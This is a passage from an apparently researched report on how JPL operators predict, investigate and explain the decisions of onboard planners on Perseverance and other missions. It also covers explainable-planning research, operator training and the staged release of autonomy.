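6. **Investigate the first failure.** The planner's data explain why C was missing, but the cause of A's failure lies elsewhere. In the test, it was the engineer's command.

C also went missing in two other tests, so an operator without the successive schedules could easily choose the wrong explanation. In one test, B ran past its allotted time and left too little for C. In the other, the engineers had not sent the command sequence that C needed. On Mars, the first case would suggest a poor estimate of B's duration, and the second a mistake in the uplink. The planner would have followed its rules in all three cases, but each would need a different correction.

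An activity that runs late needs a similar investigation. The executive delays an activity when a part is still too cold, so an operator would compare predicted and measured temperatures before suspecting the scheduling software. Waldram reports some cases in which the planner could not schedule an activity at the expected time but could still schedule it at another time. An operator who checked only whether the activity ran would miss this kind of surprise.

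### JPL's proposals for a mission to Neptune

Perseverance's team can often repeat a lost observation in the next plan, but a spacecraft flying past a distant moon may not get another opportunity. Castano and colleagues studied how people might operate an autonomous spacecraft on an imaginary mission to Neptune and its largest moon, Triton. They chose this mission for its long signal delay, slow data link and short flybys. In one of their eight scenarios, the spacecraft is mapping Triton when its software detects a plume erupting from the surface. The software interrupts the mapping to observe the plume, then revises the plan to lose as little of the map as possible.

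*A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) proposes work in three main steps, tailored to an existing planner called MEXEC. According to the paper, MEXEC has flown on a small satellite and shares some core components with Perseverance's planner.

Scientists and engineers state their intent as goals, priorities among those goals and a way to measure progress. For example, a campaign might require observations of ten plumes, each counting as 10 percent of the total. Castano and colleagues point out that missions usually leave the relationships between goals to emerge in discussion. Teams have to write them down for an onboard planner, because it may have to choose between finishing a map and photographing a plume when it can't consult anyone. Vaquero and colleagues expect teams to revise their goals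 after seeing the predicted results, because people may not be able to state formally what they want or fully understand the trade-offs.

To predict outcomes, the team specifies what might vary, such as the length of an activity or the chance that a camera resets. A program runs the plan many times with different values and groups the results. Operators can then see how often each set of observations succeeds and examine the cases that come close to a limit. The predictions are only as accurate as the assumed probabilities, some of which concern parts of the solar system that scientists barely know.

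After downlink, operators find the group of simulations that best matches what the spacecraft did. Suppose the planner skips an observation in 600 of 10,000 simulated flybys, always because an earlier activity ran late. If the real spacecraft skips it even though everything ran on time, none of those simulations explains the decision, so operators have a reason to look for a fault.

The proposal also includes software to estimate data that the spacecraft did not send. If the plume detector reports nothing, there may be no plume, the detector's threshold may be too high, or the camera may be badly adjusted. The software would compare these explanations using the detector's known error rates, the expected frequency of plumes and results from several flybys. Such an estimate can guide an investigation, but operators would need to keep it separate from measured data.

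The proposals go well beyond what Perseverance's team uses:

| Task | In use for Perseverance | Proposed for the Neptune mission |
|---|---|---|
| Stating intent | Permitted times, priorities and dependencies | Goals linked to measures of scientific progress |
| Predicting the outcome | Copilot's schedule and an SSim run of the likeliest day | Thousands of varied simulations, grouped by result |
| Reconstructing events | Schedule snapshots, the SP Dashboard and AutoRML | Comparison with matching simulations, and estimates of missing data |
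| Examining a decision | Rerunning the planner's code with test_gen | A tool that compares the planner's predictions with the reconstructed state |

In a 2023 follow-up, Castano and colleagues described the designs as relatively mature, but JPL was still building the tools and integrating them into mission systems. The last tool in the table was a prototype in testing.

### What operators made of the proposals

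Castano and colleagues tried out the approach over three days with six people, two from the research team and four from JPL flight projects. A facilitator operated mock-ups of the tools for them. On successive days the participants set goals, reviewed simulations before uplink and analysed the downlink. The researchers also added a surprise in which the spacecraft's camera reset during the flyby. The spacecraft photographed a newly discovered plume as planned, but it photographed only the lower-priority one of the features already known.

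The participants generally completed their tasks, and the predictions changed how they negotiated. A team that writes command sequences has to decide which observations to leave out, but these participants could include more than would fit, rank them and discuss how likely each was to happen. When the group added another observation, the predicted chance that one scientist's observation would succeed fell from nearly 100 percent to 70 percent. The scientist felt that this compromised the observation, although it would still probably succeed.

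The timing of the predictions mattered too. The group first saw rough estimates and argued over priorities, assuming it could not get all three observations it wanted. Detailed results from 10,000 simulated outcomes later showed a 2 percent chance of getting all three. One scientist said the team could have had "a lot of arguments and drama for nothing". Although the chance was too small to be a good basis for a plan, the scientist wanted to know about it before the argument began.

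During the downlink exercise, participants compared the data with different groups of predictions. One engineer thought this would help when some data were missing, because operators could guess what the planner had chosen before the full record arrived. This could save time, but a team might also become attached to a plausible guess, as SOHO's controllers did when they decided a working gyroscope was faulty.

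The 2023 follow-up concludes that a multi-day simulation largely validated the approach and that operators could "confidently interpret the autonomy's decisions". Operators' confidence is weaker evidence than their accuracy would be, and the three-day exercise did not measure how often they reached the right explanation or how long they took to find it. It was a qualitative evaluation with a small group, a prepared scenario and no comparison with people using existing tools, though JPL got useful feedback on the design from it.

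## Explaining a planner's decisions to the people who rely on it

JPL's reconstruction tools help operators work out afterwards what the rover did. While preparing a plan, operators want to know why the scheduler dropped one activity, why it put another at a particular hour, and what would have to change for the dropped activity to run.

### Why a missing activity is harder to diagnose than a misplaced one

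When a scheduler puts an activity at an unsuitable time, that time helps the user find the cause. If a photograph is scheduled after sunset, the user can infer that nobody entered the camera's need for daylight. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) points out that a missing activity is harder to diagnose. It has no position in the schedule to inspect, so the user has to work out which of its constraints the scheduler could not satisfy.

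The scheduler's decision about an activity may depend on the activity's permitted hours, on another activity that needs the same equipment, or on the energy used by the whole morning's work. Because the scheduler places activities in order of priority, an afternoon activity can also leave too little energy for a lower-priority morning activity.

### How Crosscheck finds the cause

To look for the reason an activity is missing from the schedule, the Crosscheck tool replays the steps in which Copilot, the ground scheduler, placed the activities one at a time. It searches for the earliest step at which the missing activity would already have failed.

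Suppose the activity is 40th in the order. Crosscheck first tries to schedule it with only the top 20 activities in the plan. If the activity fits, the obstacle comes later in the order, so the next trial includes the top 30. If it doesn't fit, the next trial includes only the top 10. Because each trial halves the range, Crosscheck needs about six trials instead of as many as 40. The last activity placed before the failure is the one in direct conflict, and the user can ignore everything below it in the order.

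An activity in these trials may depend on another activity to meet one of its requirements, such as having the drill stowed. If a trial left out the activity that stows the drill, the requirement would cause a failure unrelated to the real plan. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the trial includes every higher-priority activity that could meet it.

Crosscheck then looks for the constraints that conflict. For each constraint, it calculates the periods in which the activity could run without breaking it. If one constraint leaves no time, Crosscheck reports it as the cause. Otherwise it looks for pairs of constraints with no time in common, then groups of three, and so on. The number of combinations could become very large, but Agrawal and colleagues found that the conflicting sets in realistic plans never contained more than three constraints.

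Sometimes suitable times remain, but Copilot can't fit in the heating and awake time that the activity needs. The battery charge might fall too low, for instance, or the rover might draw too much power at once. Different start times can fail for different reasons, and Crosscheck lists every reason.

Knowing the reason helps only if the team can change something. Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover*, and Agrawal and colleagues work through several examples:

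| Why the activity fails | What the team can change |
|---|---|
| Its permitted hours conflict with a communication pass | Widen the hours, because the team cannot move the pass |
| It must run alongside another activity that needs the same equipment | Change or remove that dependency |
| It needs the drill stowed, but nothing in the plan stows it | Add an activity that does |
| Its permitted hours fall when its heaters may not run | Move the hours |
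| Other activities draw too much power at the same time | Move this activity or one of the others |

For an energy shortage, Crosscheck lists everything that has used energy since the start of the plan, with the largest user first. In the 2020 version, this list could be misleading. If the battery had filled to its limit partway through the day, the list still included activities from before that point, even though they had not contributed to the later shortage.

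JPL tested Crosscheck every week with the science planners who would use it. Agrawal and colleagues report that the planners could usually tell what to change from the short failure notes alone. People without a scheduling background didn't know some of the terms, and users needed to know that Copilot works in order of priority. These results are encouraging, but they come from the tool's developers and include no success rates or comparison with people working without Crosscheck. The mission kept the tool, and in 2025 Connell and colleagues describe it as the way to find out why an activity does not fit.

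### Repairing the conflict between P and Q

In the earlier example, the scheduler gave the rover's mast to activity P from 12:00 to 12:40 and then dropped Q, which needed it for 30 minutes and had to finish by 12:45. Crosscheck would find that Q fits when it is alone in the plan and fails once P is there. It would then compare two constraints:

| Constraint on Q | Start times it allows |
|---|---|
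| Permitted hours | 12:00 to 12:15 |
| Mast free for 30 minutes | Up to 11:30, or from 12:40 |
| Both together | None |

The team can fix the plan by changing either row. If the team extends Q's permitted hours to 13:10, Q can start at 12:40, when P finishes. The earlier fix, keeping P from starting before 12:30, changes the second row by freeing the mast at noon. The user has to work out these times, because in 2020 Crosscheck identified the conflict but didn't suggest specific changes.

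Both repairs work in the forecast, but the second, running Q first, is safer on Mars. With Q's hours extended to 13:10, Q has to start by 12:40, so the rover will drop it if P runs even a few minutes late. If Q goes first and runs late, P can still start at any time up to 13:20. Crosscheck explains a single predicted schedule, so a user who makes the first change will see the failure disappear and may not notice how fragile the new plan is.

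### Comparing the plan with the one the user expected

Crosscheck's answer, that P was using the mast, is true, but an operator might still ask why Q didn't go first. Researchers call the answer to such a question a contrastive explanation, because it explains why the planner produced plan A rather than plan B, which the user expected.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* describes one way to produce such an explanation, which is to turn the user's question into an extra constraint and make a second plan that satisfies it, so that the user can compare the two plans. For "Why didn't Q run at noon?", the constraint is that Q must start at 12:00. The second plan is then the schedule in which Q goes first and P follows. Both activities run, so the operator's plan was better than the planner's.

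This is a more useful answer than "the mast was busy" because it shows the operator that the rover could have done both activities and that the obstacle was the planner's method. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues note that a contrastive question can expose either a gap in the user's understanding or a weakness in the planner. In one of their simulations, a planner with ten seconds to search sent a robot around one side of a table. Given about 30 seconds, it found the route on the other side that the user had expected.

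The method requires the user to describe an alternative. Brandão and colleagues had to enter a robot's expected path point by point, which they considered too slow for a fast-paced mission. Asking for a different start time is much easier. But some operators notice that a schedule looks wrong before they have an alternative in mind, and a list of conflicting constraints is a better starting point for them.

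### Correcting the user's model

A second method starts from the user's beliefs instead of an alternative plan. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues argue that people need an explanation when a plan makes sense in the planner's model of the world but not in their own. Model reconciliation means searching for corrections to the user's model that make the plan reasonable in it.

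The definition uses costs. Let *C*(π, *M*) be the cost of plan π according to model *M*, and let *C*\*(*M*) be the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The planner's plan π is the cheapest in its own model, but not in the user's. A complete explanation is a set of corrections that turns the user's model into a new model *M′* for which

*C*(π, *M′*) = *C*\*(*M′*)

Every correction to the user's model must agree with the planner's model, so the system cannot persuade the user with something false. The smallest set of these corrections that fully explains the plan is called the minimally complete explanation.

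Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm. To carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know that the robot must tuck its arm before moving will think this step is a waste of time. Telling them that one fact is enough to justify the step. Their model of the robot still omits that it must also lower its torso before moving, but the explanation doesn't need to include this because tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically.

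An explanation this short can stop working when the person learns more. If the person later hears that the robot must crouch before moving, the plan will look wrong again because it has no separate crouching step. Chakraborti and colleagues define a second type, the minimally monotonic explanation, which remains valid whatever other facts the person learns. In this case it has two parts: moving requires a crouch, and tucking the arm produces one. A rover team that works with the same planner for years has good reason to prefer the second type.

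Model reconciliation works well for the earlier battery example, where the planner's decisions make sense once the operator learns that it uses the measured charge. It is harder to apply to P and Q. Suppose an operator thinks that P does not need the mast and so expects both activities to start at noon. Correcting that belief helps, but it doesn't make the planner's schedule, which drops Q, the best one. If the model penalizes dropping an activity, the best schedule after the correction still runs Q and then P, and no other true facts about the two activities would change that.

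The definition fails here because it assumes that the planner has found the best plan in its own model, which Perseverance's planner often does not do. It also assumes that people can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, describes the aim more broadly as bringing the two models to agree on some property of the decision. For Perseverance, the useful property would be "this is what the planner does with this input". The correction would then be the rule that the planner places the higher-priority activity first, as early as possible, and never moves it. An operator who knows this rule will expect the planner to drop Q, even if they would prefer to keep it.

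There are practical obstacles too. As in the state-by-state comparison, someone has to describe what the user believes. The search for the smallest explanation can also be slow. In one of Chakraborti and colleagues' test problems, it took 18 seconds when the two models had three differences and almost two hours when they had ten. There may also be more than one smallest explanation, and the 2020 survey notes that people prefer some explanations to others that are equivalent in theory.

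### Language models that explain schedules

Recent research uses language models to put explanations into ordinary sentences. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues tested this on project schedules and university degree plans in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026). A student might ask why the plan does not put an introductory programming course in the fourth semester. Their system adds that placement as a constraint and requires the new plan to be at least as good as the original. If no such plan exists, a conventional solver finds a small set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied. The system links the constraints that affect the same decisions, and a language model turns the resulting graph into a paragraph.

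In the programming example, eight constraints explained the answer. The model mentioned all eight when it received them as a graph, but only three when it received them as a plain list. Across 65 pairs of explanations per problem type, the graph raised the average share of reasons mentioned from 64 to 84 percent for degree plans and from 69 to 85 percent for project schedules.

Without the solver's analysis, the language model made a more serious mistake. When asked why the course was not in the third semester, it answered that placing it there would violate other courses' prerequisites. But the third semester was allowed and would have produced an equally good plan. The answer followed the question's implied premise that something must be wrong with the alternative. An operator who received a similar answer about a rover might needlessly give up a good observation.

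Lera-Leri and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was a leading model in March 2025 but is far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but they can still answer differently when a problem is reworded. Sharma and Sharma (2026) found this inconsistency when they tested thirteen models on the 1,132 scheduling problems in *SCHEDBench*. The benchmark tests whether models can produce schedules, not explain them, but its results are still a good reason to let a solver find the conflict and use the language model only to describe it.

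For a rover, describing the conflict may be easy. When there were fewer than five reasons, the language model's output included them all even without the graph, and Crosscheck's conflicts have at most three. Finding the right reasons is harder when the planner does not look for the best schedule. If an operator asked Lera-Leri and colleagues' system why Q did not run at noon, it would find no conflict, because the original constraints allow both activities. It could report that the operator's alternative was valid, but explaining why Q was missing would also require a record of the planner's steps.

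The study measured completeness and used a standard formula to estimate how many years of education a reader would need, but it did not include any users. The explanations of degree plans scored about 21 years, with or without the graph, which is well beyond the education of the undergraduates who would read them.

### Whether explanations improve prediction

Studies with people are more informative, although many measure opinions. Brandão and colleagues showed four types of explanation of robot movements to 29 roboticists with a median of four years' experience. Median satisfaction with each type was 6 out of 7. The participants gave the planners they normally used a median rating of 4, which was neutral, for how well they explained failures. The study did not test what the participants had understood from the explanations. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*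 (2020) also relied mainly on people's ratings of their own understanding and trust, and on which explanation they preferred.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to the 2017 paper, put model reconciliation to a more demanding test in two studies about a robot searching a damaged building. In the first, 22 people played the robot, and each explained 12 routes to a teammate by marking corrections on the teammate's outdated map. Most of the 12 people with no length limit marked every difference, while most of the ten who had to be brief chose the smallest set of corrections that justified the route, as the algorithm would have done. Some participants also compared the route with particular alternatives without being asked, combining reconciliation with contrastive explanation.

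In the second study, 27 people judged whether the robot's routes on 12 maps were the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and five for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations were right in the great majority of cases, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But the study had no group without access to explanations, so it cannot show how much they helped. All the routes were workable, so the study also cannot show whether explanations would have increased trust in a robot that made bad plans.

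About a third of the time, people asked for an explanation even when the route was already the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of working out the best route. These requests are evidence against the method's assumption that people can plan as well as the planner.

In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020), participants decided whether a plan was the best one for a given set of preferences, some with contrastive explanations and some without. The explanations made people significantly more likely to decide correctly and raised their confidence by 0.43 standard deviations. When the planner was optimizing for different preferences from the user's, participants were right less often, but their confidence did not fall noticeably. A confident user may therefore fail to notice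 that the planner has the wrong goal.

Neither Brandão and colleagues nor Chakraborti and colleagues asked participants to predict what the planner would do in a new situation, which is a different task from judging a finished plan. An operator could fully understand why the planner dropped Q on a mild day and still conclude that P and Q never fit together. On a cold day, when P's parts are not warm until 12:30, that operator would wrongly expect the planner to drop Q again. An explanation that included the general rule should prevent this mistake. To test this, researchers could explain one dropped activity to two groups, give only one group the general rule, and ask both to predict the schedule for several new plans.

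### What to explain and what to automate

JPL's engineers address some of these problems differently, by removing the need for an explanation. Hazelrig and colleagues write that "anything that could be automated 'behind the scenes' was best". They had found that even a simple concept took a seminar to teach, and that a complex one also took extra software to reduce the work. Connell and colleagues similarly concluded that more capabilities do not always make software better, because operators can keep only so much in mind. The planner supports more complicated dependencies than the planning tool lets people use.

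If software can identify its own mistake and easily correct it, explaining the mistake to a person wastes that person's time. Responses from the roboticists in Brandão and colleagues' study provide some independent support for this. One explanation the roboticists read was that the planner had failed because it began its search from a poor starting point and would have succeeded from another. Three of the 29 replied that the planner should have tried several starting points by default.

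The "nuisance" dropped activities were a good case for automation because the remedy was simply to start heating earlier, which required no real decision from operators.

Hiding a planner's behaviour is riskier when that behaviour affects choices people still make. Operators set the permitted hours, so they need to know about the planner's early starts. Hazelrig and colleagues accept this and advise designers to "show the system bias" so that users can work with it. Similarly, airline pilots did worst at explaining surprises that depended on hidden calculations.

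Some cases fall between these two. The planning tool originally combined the permitted times of several observations by keeping only the times that suited all of them. Teams found this too strict and accepted a looser method that Hazelrig and colleagues expected to work 99 percent of the time. That is reasonable for daily planning, but the method will eventually fail for a team that makes hundreds of plans, and someone will then need to know that the tool approximated.

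Automatic corrections should be easy to find, even if most users never look for them. If the planning tool adds 20 minutes of heating and the rover then lacks the energy for another observation, an operator who cannot see the addition may blame the battery forecast. A label on the added heating that gives the reason for it would let the operator find the cause without training in the flight software.

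## Training operators and releasing autonomy in stages

Perseverance's team had to learn to work with an onboard planner in the middle of a mission, while still planning the rover's activities. Waldram describes the problem as changing methods substantially without disrupting operations. JPL introduced Simple Planner gradually, so that people could practise before each increase in its autonomy. Even so, Connell and colleagues report that winning people's agreement and trust was often harder than building the software.

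The mission team had hoped to start using the planner 90 days after the February 2021 landing. But JPL paused the project from April 2020 to May 2022, according to Moffi and colleagues, and the planner did not take over routine operations until more than two and a half years after landing. The delay gave operators more time to prepare.

### Practising with constraints first

From landing, people could use the planning tool to describe an activity by its permitted hours and dependencies, as the onboard planner would later require, although the rover still followed a master sequence. Hazelrig and colleagues recall that training often covered both the current way of doing a task and its replacement. They found that users already knew what they wanted, and "the trick is to get them to be upfront about it." Someone used to asking for a photograph at two o'clock now had to decide whether one or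 three would do as well. The mission formally adopted planning with constraints on 25 August 2023, six weeks before the planner took control.

People learned to state constraints through this practice, but got little feedback on whether they had stated them well. Suppose a scientist permits a photograph at any time between 10:00 and 16:00 but needs the low sun of late afternoon. The ground team might happen to schedule it for 15:30 in a master sequence, and nobody would notice the mistake, whereas the onboard planner would usually take the photograph at 10:00.

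### Rehearsals on Earth and trials on Mars

| Date | Step | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Run on the testbed rover, a near-copy of Perseverance on Earth | The planner carried out a plan made up mainly of remote observations |
| November 2022 | Fuller testbed run | The planner controlled a drive for the first time, and the team assessed the data and planned again |
| April to September 2023 | Tabletop exercises | Teams built plans with the ground tools, without running the flight software |
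| May to July 2023 | Three trials on Mars | The planner took control of progressively more of Perseverance's work |
| 2–14 August 2023 | Full rehearsal | Operations teams planned successive sols for the testbed rover to realistic deadlines |
| 5 October 2023 | First routine use | The planner replaced the master sequence |

In the first trial on Mars, the planner controlled Perseverance for about 30 minutes and ran only dummy activities, which moved no mechanisms. It started some of them early or late and stopped others that ran too long. The next trial added communication passes, sleep and heating. In the last trial, the planner ran real scientific and engineering work for a full sol.

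The team had written the plans for these trials well in advance, so the trials showed that the software worked on the real rover, but not that people could plan with it against a deadline. The August rehearsal tested whether they could. The team planned a sol, ran it on the testbed rover and used the data to plan the next one. This let operators compare what they had expected with what the planner did, and act on the difference. Waldram notes that JPL's Mars missions have rarely, if ever, attempted a rehearsal on this scale during operations.

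The organisers marked all the rehearsal's objectives as met except heating that continued from one plan into the next, which they marked as partly met. The objectives included understanding how the rover would carry out a plan and how to interpret the results. Waldram describes no test of that understanding, so the mark shows that people completed the exercise but not how well they could predict the planner.

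Problems found in testing also affected what operators had to know. Parjan and Gaines report that the test campaign for the first release resolved 57 anomalies. Engineers fixed some in the software and worked around others, for example by giving operators a new rule to follow. A workaround avoids the risk of changing flight software, but people then have to remember it or have a ground tool check it.

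### Courses and an expert in the room

In July 2023, JPL taught a course called "Flight School" in seven live sessions, with more than ten hours of material. Over 150 staff took part. The sessions covered the basic ideas, the work of each planning stage, how to analyze downlinked data and how to respond to anomalies. JPL recorded them for people who joined later.

Ten hours is short compared with the normal training for a rover operations job. Verma and colleagues write that new members of the team that drives the rover and operates its arm train half time for two to twelve months. They first watch real shifts, then do more and more of the work under supervision. Flight School added a new method to skills that most of its students already had, but it could not give them the same experience of watching the planner at work.

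JPL helped fill this gap with a temporary role, the onboard planner (OBP) Chair. The chair was an expert in how the planner scheduled activities, and worked with the people preparing plans and those analysing the results. Parjan, who had tested the flight software, was one of the chairs. When an activity ran at an unexpected time, operators could ask someone who had seen many similar cases in testing.

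Having an expert available can also keep colleagues from learning, because asking is quicker than working out the answer. JPL limited this risk by making the role temporary, and other engineers took over its duties after about six months. If the role began with the planner's first use, it ended around April 2024, just before operators had to get used to a less restricted planner. However, several of the planner's developers and testers stayed on the project, so the team still had access to their knowledge.

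### What JPL promised the scientists

Moffi and colleagues describe a concern that the "shiny & new" system would harm the science, with the team's attention shifting to debugging it and discovering its unexpected behaviour. From February to May 2023, the Simple Planner team met the instrument teams every week to work through the changes. Waldram lists the assurances that scientists received:

- The planner could adjust the time of an activity, but scientists still controlled when it was allowed to happen.
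- Scientists would still decide what each activity contained.
- The system would not degrade the science, and could sometimes get them more of what they wanted.
- The change was worth the effort because the rover's generator produces less power each year, which makes efficiency more important.

The first two assurances gave scientists a simple and largely accurate mental model. A scientist who remembered them would not have been surprised when the dust devil film ran two hours early. But these assurances did not cover the case where the planner dropped an activity because a more important one had taken its time or equipment. The promise not to degrade the science was harder to keep than the others, since it depended on people setting the permitted hours and priorities well.

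Scientists could protect an observation by narrowing its permitted hours, even to a single start time. This made the rover easier to predict but left the planner less room to save time and energy. Scientists had kept similar control over AEGIS by setting its selection criteria.

### Two releases

JPL called the releases SP1 and SP2. Waldram compares SP1 to an accordion, because activities could stretch, shrink and move in time but stayed in the same order.

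| | First release, from October 2023 | Second release, complete by May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the planner could change | Start times within set limits, periods of sleep and heating | Also the order of activities, the choice of optional ones and how far a drive could extend |
| What operators had to predict | How far each activity would move | Also which would come first and which optional ones would run |
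| Main cost | Idle time and unused energy | More possible versions of the day |

The flight software could already reorder activities in the first release, but the ground tools prevented this by automatically adding dependencies and time limits to every plan. Connell and colleagues considered the extra development worthwhile for building trust and spreading out the testing. Engineers tested the second release's additional features while operators used the first.

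These restrictions made prediction much simpler. Five activities can run in 120 different orders, but the first release allowed only one. Three optional activities give eight combinations of which ones run. The constraints in a real plan rule out many of these possibilities, but operators still have to know which remain.

Keeping the order of activities fixed could waste time. Suppose an instrument needs another 20 minutes to warm up, and the next activity is a photograph that needs no heating. In the first release, the rover has to wait for the instrument, but in the second it can take the photograph first if the team's constraints allow it.

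The first release also lacked optional activities, so the planner could save energy but had fewer ways to use it on the same sol. Parjan and Gaines reported early in this period that 20 percent of the saved energy was wasted because the battery had reached its limit. Chien later estimated that optional activities added about 7.7 percent to the rover's other activities over more than 300 sols, which gives a rough idea of what the mission gave up during the seven months of the first release.

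Lifting the restrictions did not end the waste, partly because the ground forecasts were still conservative and operators were sometimes cautious too. Verma and colleagues write that operators avoided or limited self-guided drives on difficult terrain until the rover had built up a record there. In the planner's first year, operators attempted only one long weekend drive of the kind JPL had envisaged for it.

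JPL originally planned a third release, in which the rover could pause an activity for a communication pass and resume it afterwards, but decided that the simpler system was efficient enough. Skipping the third release reduced testing and gave operators one less behaviour to learn.

### Agreeing in advance when to go back

Before the planner took over, the team discussed what would make it return to master sequences. Hazelrig and colleagues list these criteria:

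- **Long shifts.** Ten hours was acceptable on the first day if the causes looked temporary. After that, the team would reassess if several single-sol plans in a row took 8 to 8.5 hours. For plans covering several sols, a long shift meant nine hours or more.
- **Too many workarounds.** The team would multiply the complexity of each workaround by how long people would need it, then add up the "pain" for each role and for the whole shift.
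- **Gaps in checking.** A problem with the SSim simulator that left commands inadequately checked could force a return.
- **Heating trouble.** The team would probably go back "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly".

The team would also decide by Thursday whether to use the planner for Friday's three-sol plan, which would keep the rover working through the weekend. In one tabletop exercise, staff rehearsed the fallback by switching between the two methods in both directions.

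Writing the criteria down beforehand made it harder for enthusiasm or embarrassment to influence the decision later. But the criteria covered workload and safety, not how often the rover surprised its operators. Confusion might have shown up indirectly, since confused people tend to take longer, but a harmless surprise would not have counted.

The mission did not want to keep both methods in everyday use. Waldram explains that this would have meant maintaining two sets of procedures, training people in both and accepting a greater risk of commanding errors. The Simple Planner team therefore looked for every task that operators could do only with the old method, and found at least a workable solution for each before the change.

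### How much the rollout explains

The mission has kept the planner as its normal method. Hazelrig and colleagues reported in March 2025 that planning had become an hour shorter since the rollout and took less than six hours on average for a single sol. The original goal was five hours.

These results are good evidence that the team could adopt the planner without serious disruption, but weaker evidence that the training or the staged release were the reason, because no similar team adopted it without them. Planning may also have become faster because people gained experience and developers improved the ground tools. Constraint-based planning could have saved some of the time even without a planner on the rover. Staffing also changed in February 2024, when the robotic operations team lost 17 percent of its staff within a week through layoffs and one planned departure.

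The planner's early benefits also helped win people over. Some people had told the developers that using it to collect rock samples would be too complex and risky. In its first two weeks, the planner recovered quickly from two failed sampling attempts, which suggested otherwise. Operators who saw this had a good reason to accept the system, regardless of how well they had understood the course. Hazelrig and colleagues write that an autonomous system needs "a lot of goodwill and 'wins'" to survive the times when it does not work properly.

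Waldram attributes the operators' trust to their growing used to constraints, the developers' validation of how the ground model represented those constraints, and the time and energy the mission saved. This explanation is plausible, but the people describing the rollout also ran it or built the system, and they were open about persuasion being part of their work. Hazelrig and colleagues, for example, thank Raymond Francis as "Salesman of the Year"; he also led the engineering of AEGIS.

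The change between releases is a better comparison than the change from master sequences. The team could measure how much harder the rover became to predict once the planner could reorder activities by comparing its forecasts with the as-run plans from before and after May 2024. JPL does not appear to have published such a comparison.

### How Earth Observing One phased in its autonomy

JPL had introduced onboard planning gradually once before, on Earth Observing One, a NASA satellite that took images of Earth. Its software searched the images for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods, then scheduled new observations in response. The software ran experimentally from 2003 and became the main operations system in November 2004 (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006, *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One*).

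The team agreed in advance on four abilities that the software had to demonstrate five times each. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* lists them as taking an image, sending data to Earth, deciding which data to keep, and choosing a new target after analysing an image. The software completed these 20 experiments by May 2004. It ran on the data recorder's processor instead of the main computer. It could act only within set periods, so operators could limit when they had to anticipate its decisions, much as the fixed order limited what Perseverance's operators had to anticipate.

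The developers also flew a simpler planning method than the software could support, partly to make the software's behaviour more predictable. The satellite had already completed its main mission, so they could accept more risk than they could have on a newly launched one. Perseverance was also in an extended mission when its planner took over.

JPL treated acceptance by scientists as a separate risk. It paid several science teams to help develop the system and expected them to promote it to their colleagues. Their support is therefore weak evidence that introducing the system gradually persuaded them. The savings were also persuasive. Annual operating costs fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, and JPL attributed about half the reduction to the software. Chien and colleagues say that these savings were instrumental in extending the mission from 2005 to 2007.

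Earth Observing One's operators also had to learn how their own actions affected the planner. When they sent commands directly to the satellite, its state and resources changed in ways the planning software could not account for, and the software could disrupt much of the schedule in response.

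## How knowledge of onboard software is lost on long missions

When new software arrives, the people on the mission at the time receive training. If the mission lasts for decades, most of them will leave before it ends, and their successors will have to predict the behavior of software they did not write, test or see introduced.

Designers move to other projects after launch, often without recording the reasons for their decisions. Some onboard behaviour is so rare that nobody on the current team has seen or rehearsed it. Programming languages and ground tools become obsolete. The spacecraft also ages, so a prediction that was right ten years ago may now be wrong.

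Marisa Cohn's *Convivial Decay* describes how engineers at JPL dealt with these problems on Cassini, which launched in 1997 and reached Saturn in 2004. Cohn spent nine months with the team around 2010, interviewed 30 key informants and sat in on about 200 meetings. The mission was then entering its last phase, with seven years to run and less money and fewer people than before. Cohn changed names, merged some engineers into composites and lightly fictionalised some events, so the account is better evidence of how the team reasoned than of exactly what went wrong on the spacecraft.

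### A designer's theory and an operator's theory

One of Cassini's twelve instruments kept short-circuiting, and unexplained electrical charge was building up on the spacecraft. In *Lifetime Issues*, Cohn (2017) recounts a tense meeting about whether to turn the instrument back on. Doing so might endanger the other instruments and the five years of flight that the remaining fuel allowed, if the fault could spread, but leaving it off meant its scientists would get no more data.

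An engineer who had helped design and assemble Cassini in the 1990s flew in to present one theory of the fault. This engineer knew the wiring and the manufacturers' specifications at first hand. Another engineer, who had maintained the spacecraft in flight for years and knew how it had behaved since launch, presented a competing theory. He argued that the specifications were based on simulations and estimates, and that nobody had ever seen what happens to these resistors and capacitors after so long in a vacuum.

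The lead spacecraft engineer had run tests on Cassini before launch and then stayed to operate it. Her managers had chosen her for operations because she had "touched the spacecraft". After the meeting, she traced the wires with her finger on a circuit diagram, on a model of the spacecraft and in a thick binder of assembly photographs.

Few people at the laboratory had such a background. Staff had a saying that the people who design a spacecraft never fly it. Many of Cassini's managers and engineers changed around the time it passed Jupiter on the way to Saturn. Operations also had less prestige than design, so the lead engineer felt she was "dropping out of the game" when she stayed on for operations.

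Cohn does not report which theory was right. The team generally responded to such events with great caution and put the spacecraft's safety ahead of its science.

### Discovery or forgetting

After an anomaly, Cassini's engineers asked whether they had discovered something new about the spacecraft or forgotten something the organisation once knew. The answer affects what a team should do next, because an old file or a retired colleague may explain a forgotten behaviour but not one that nobody has seen.

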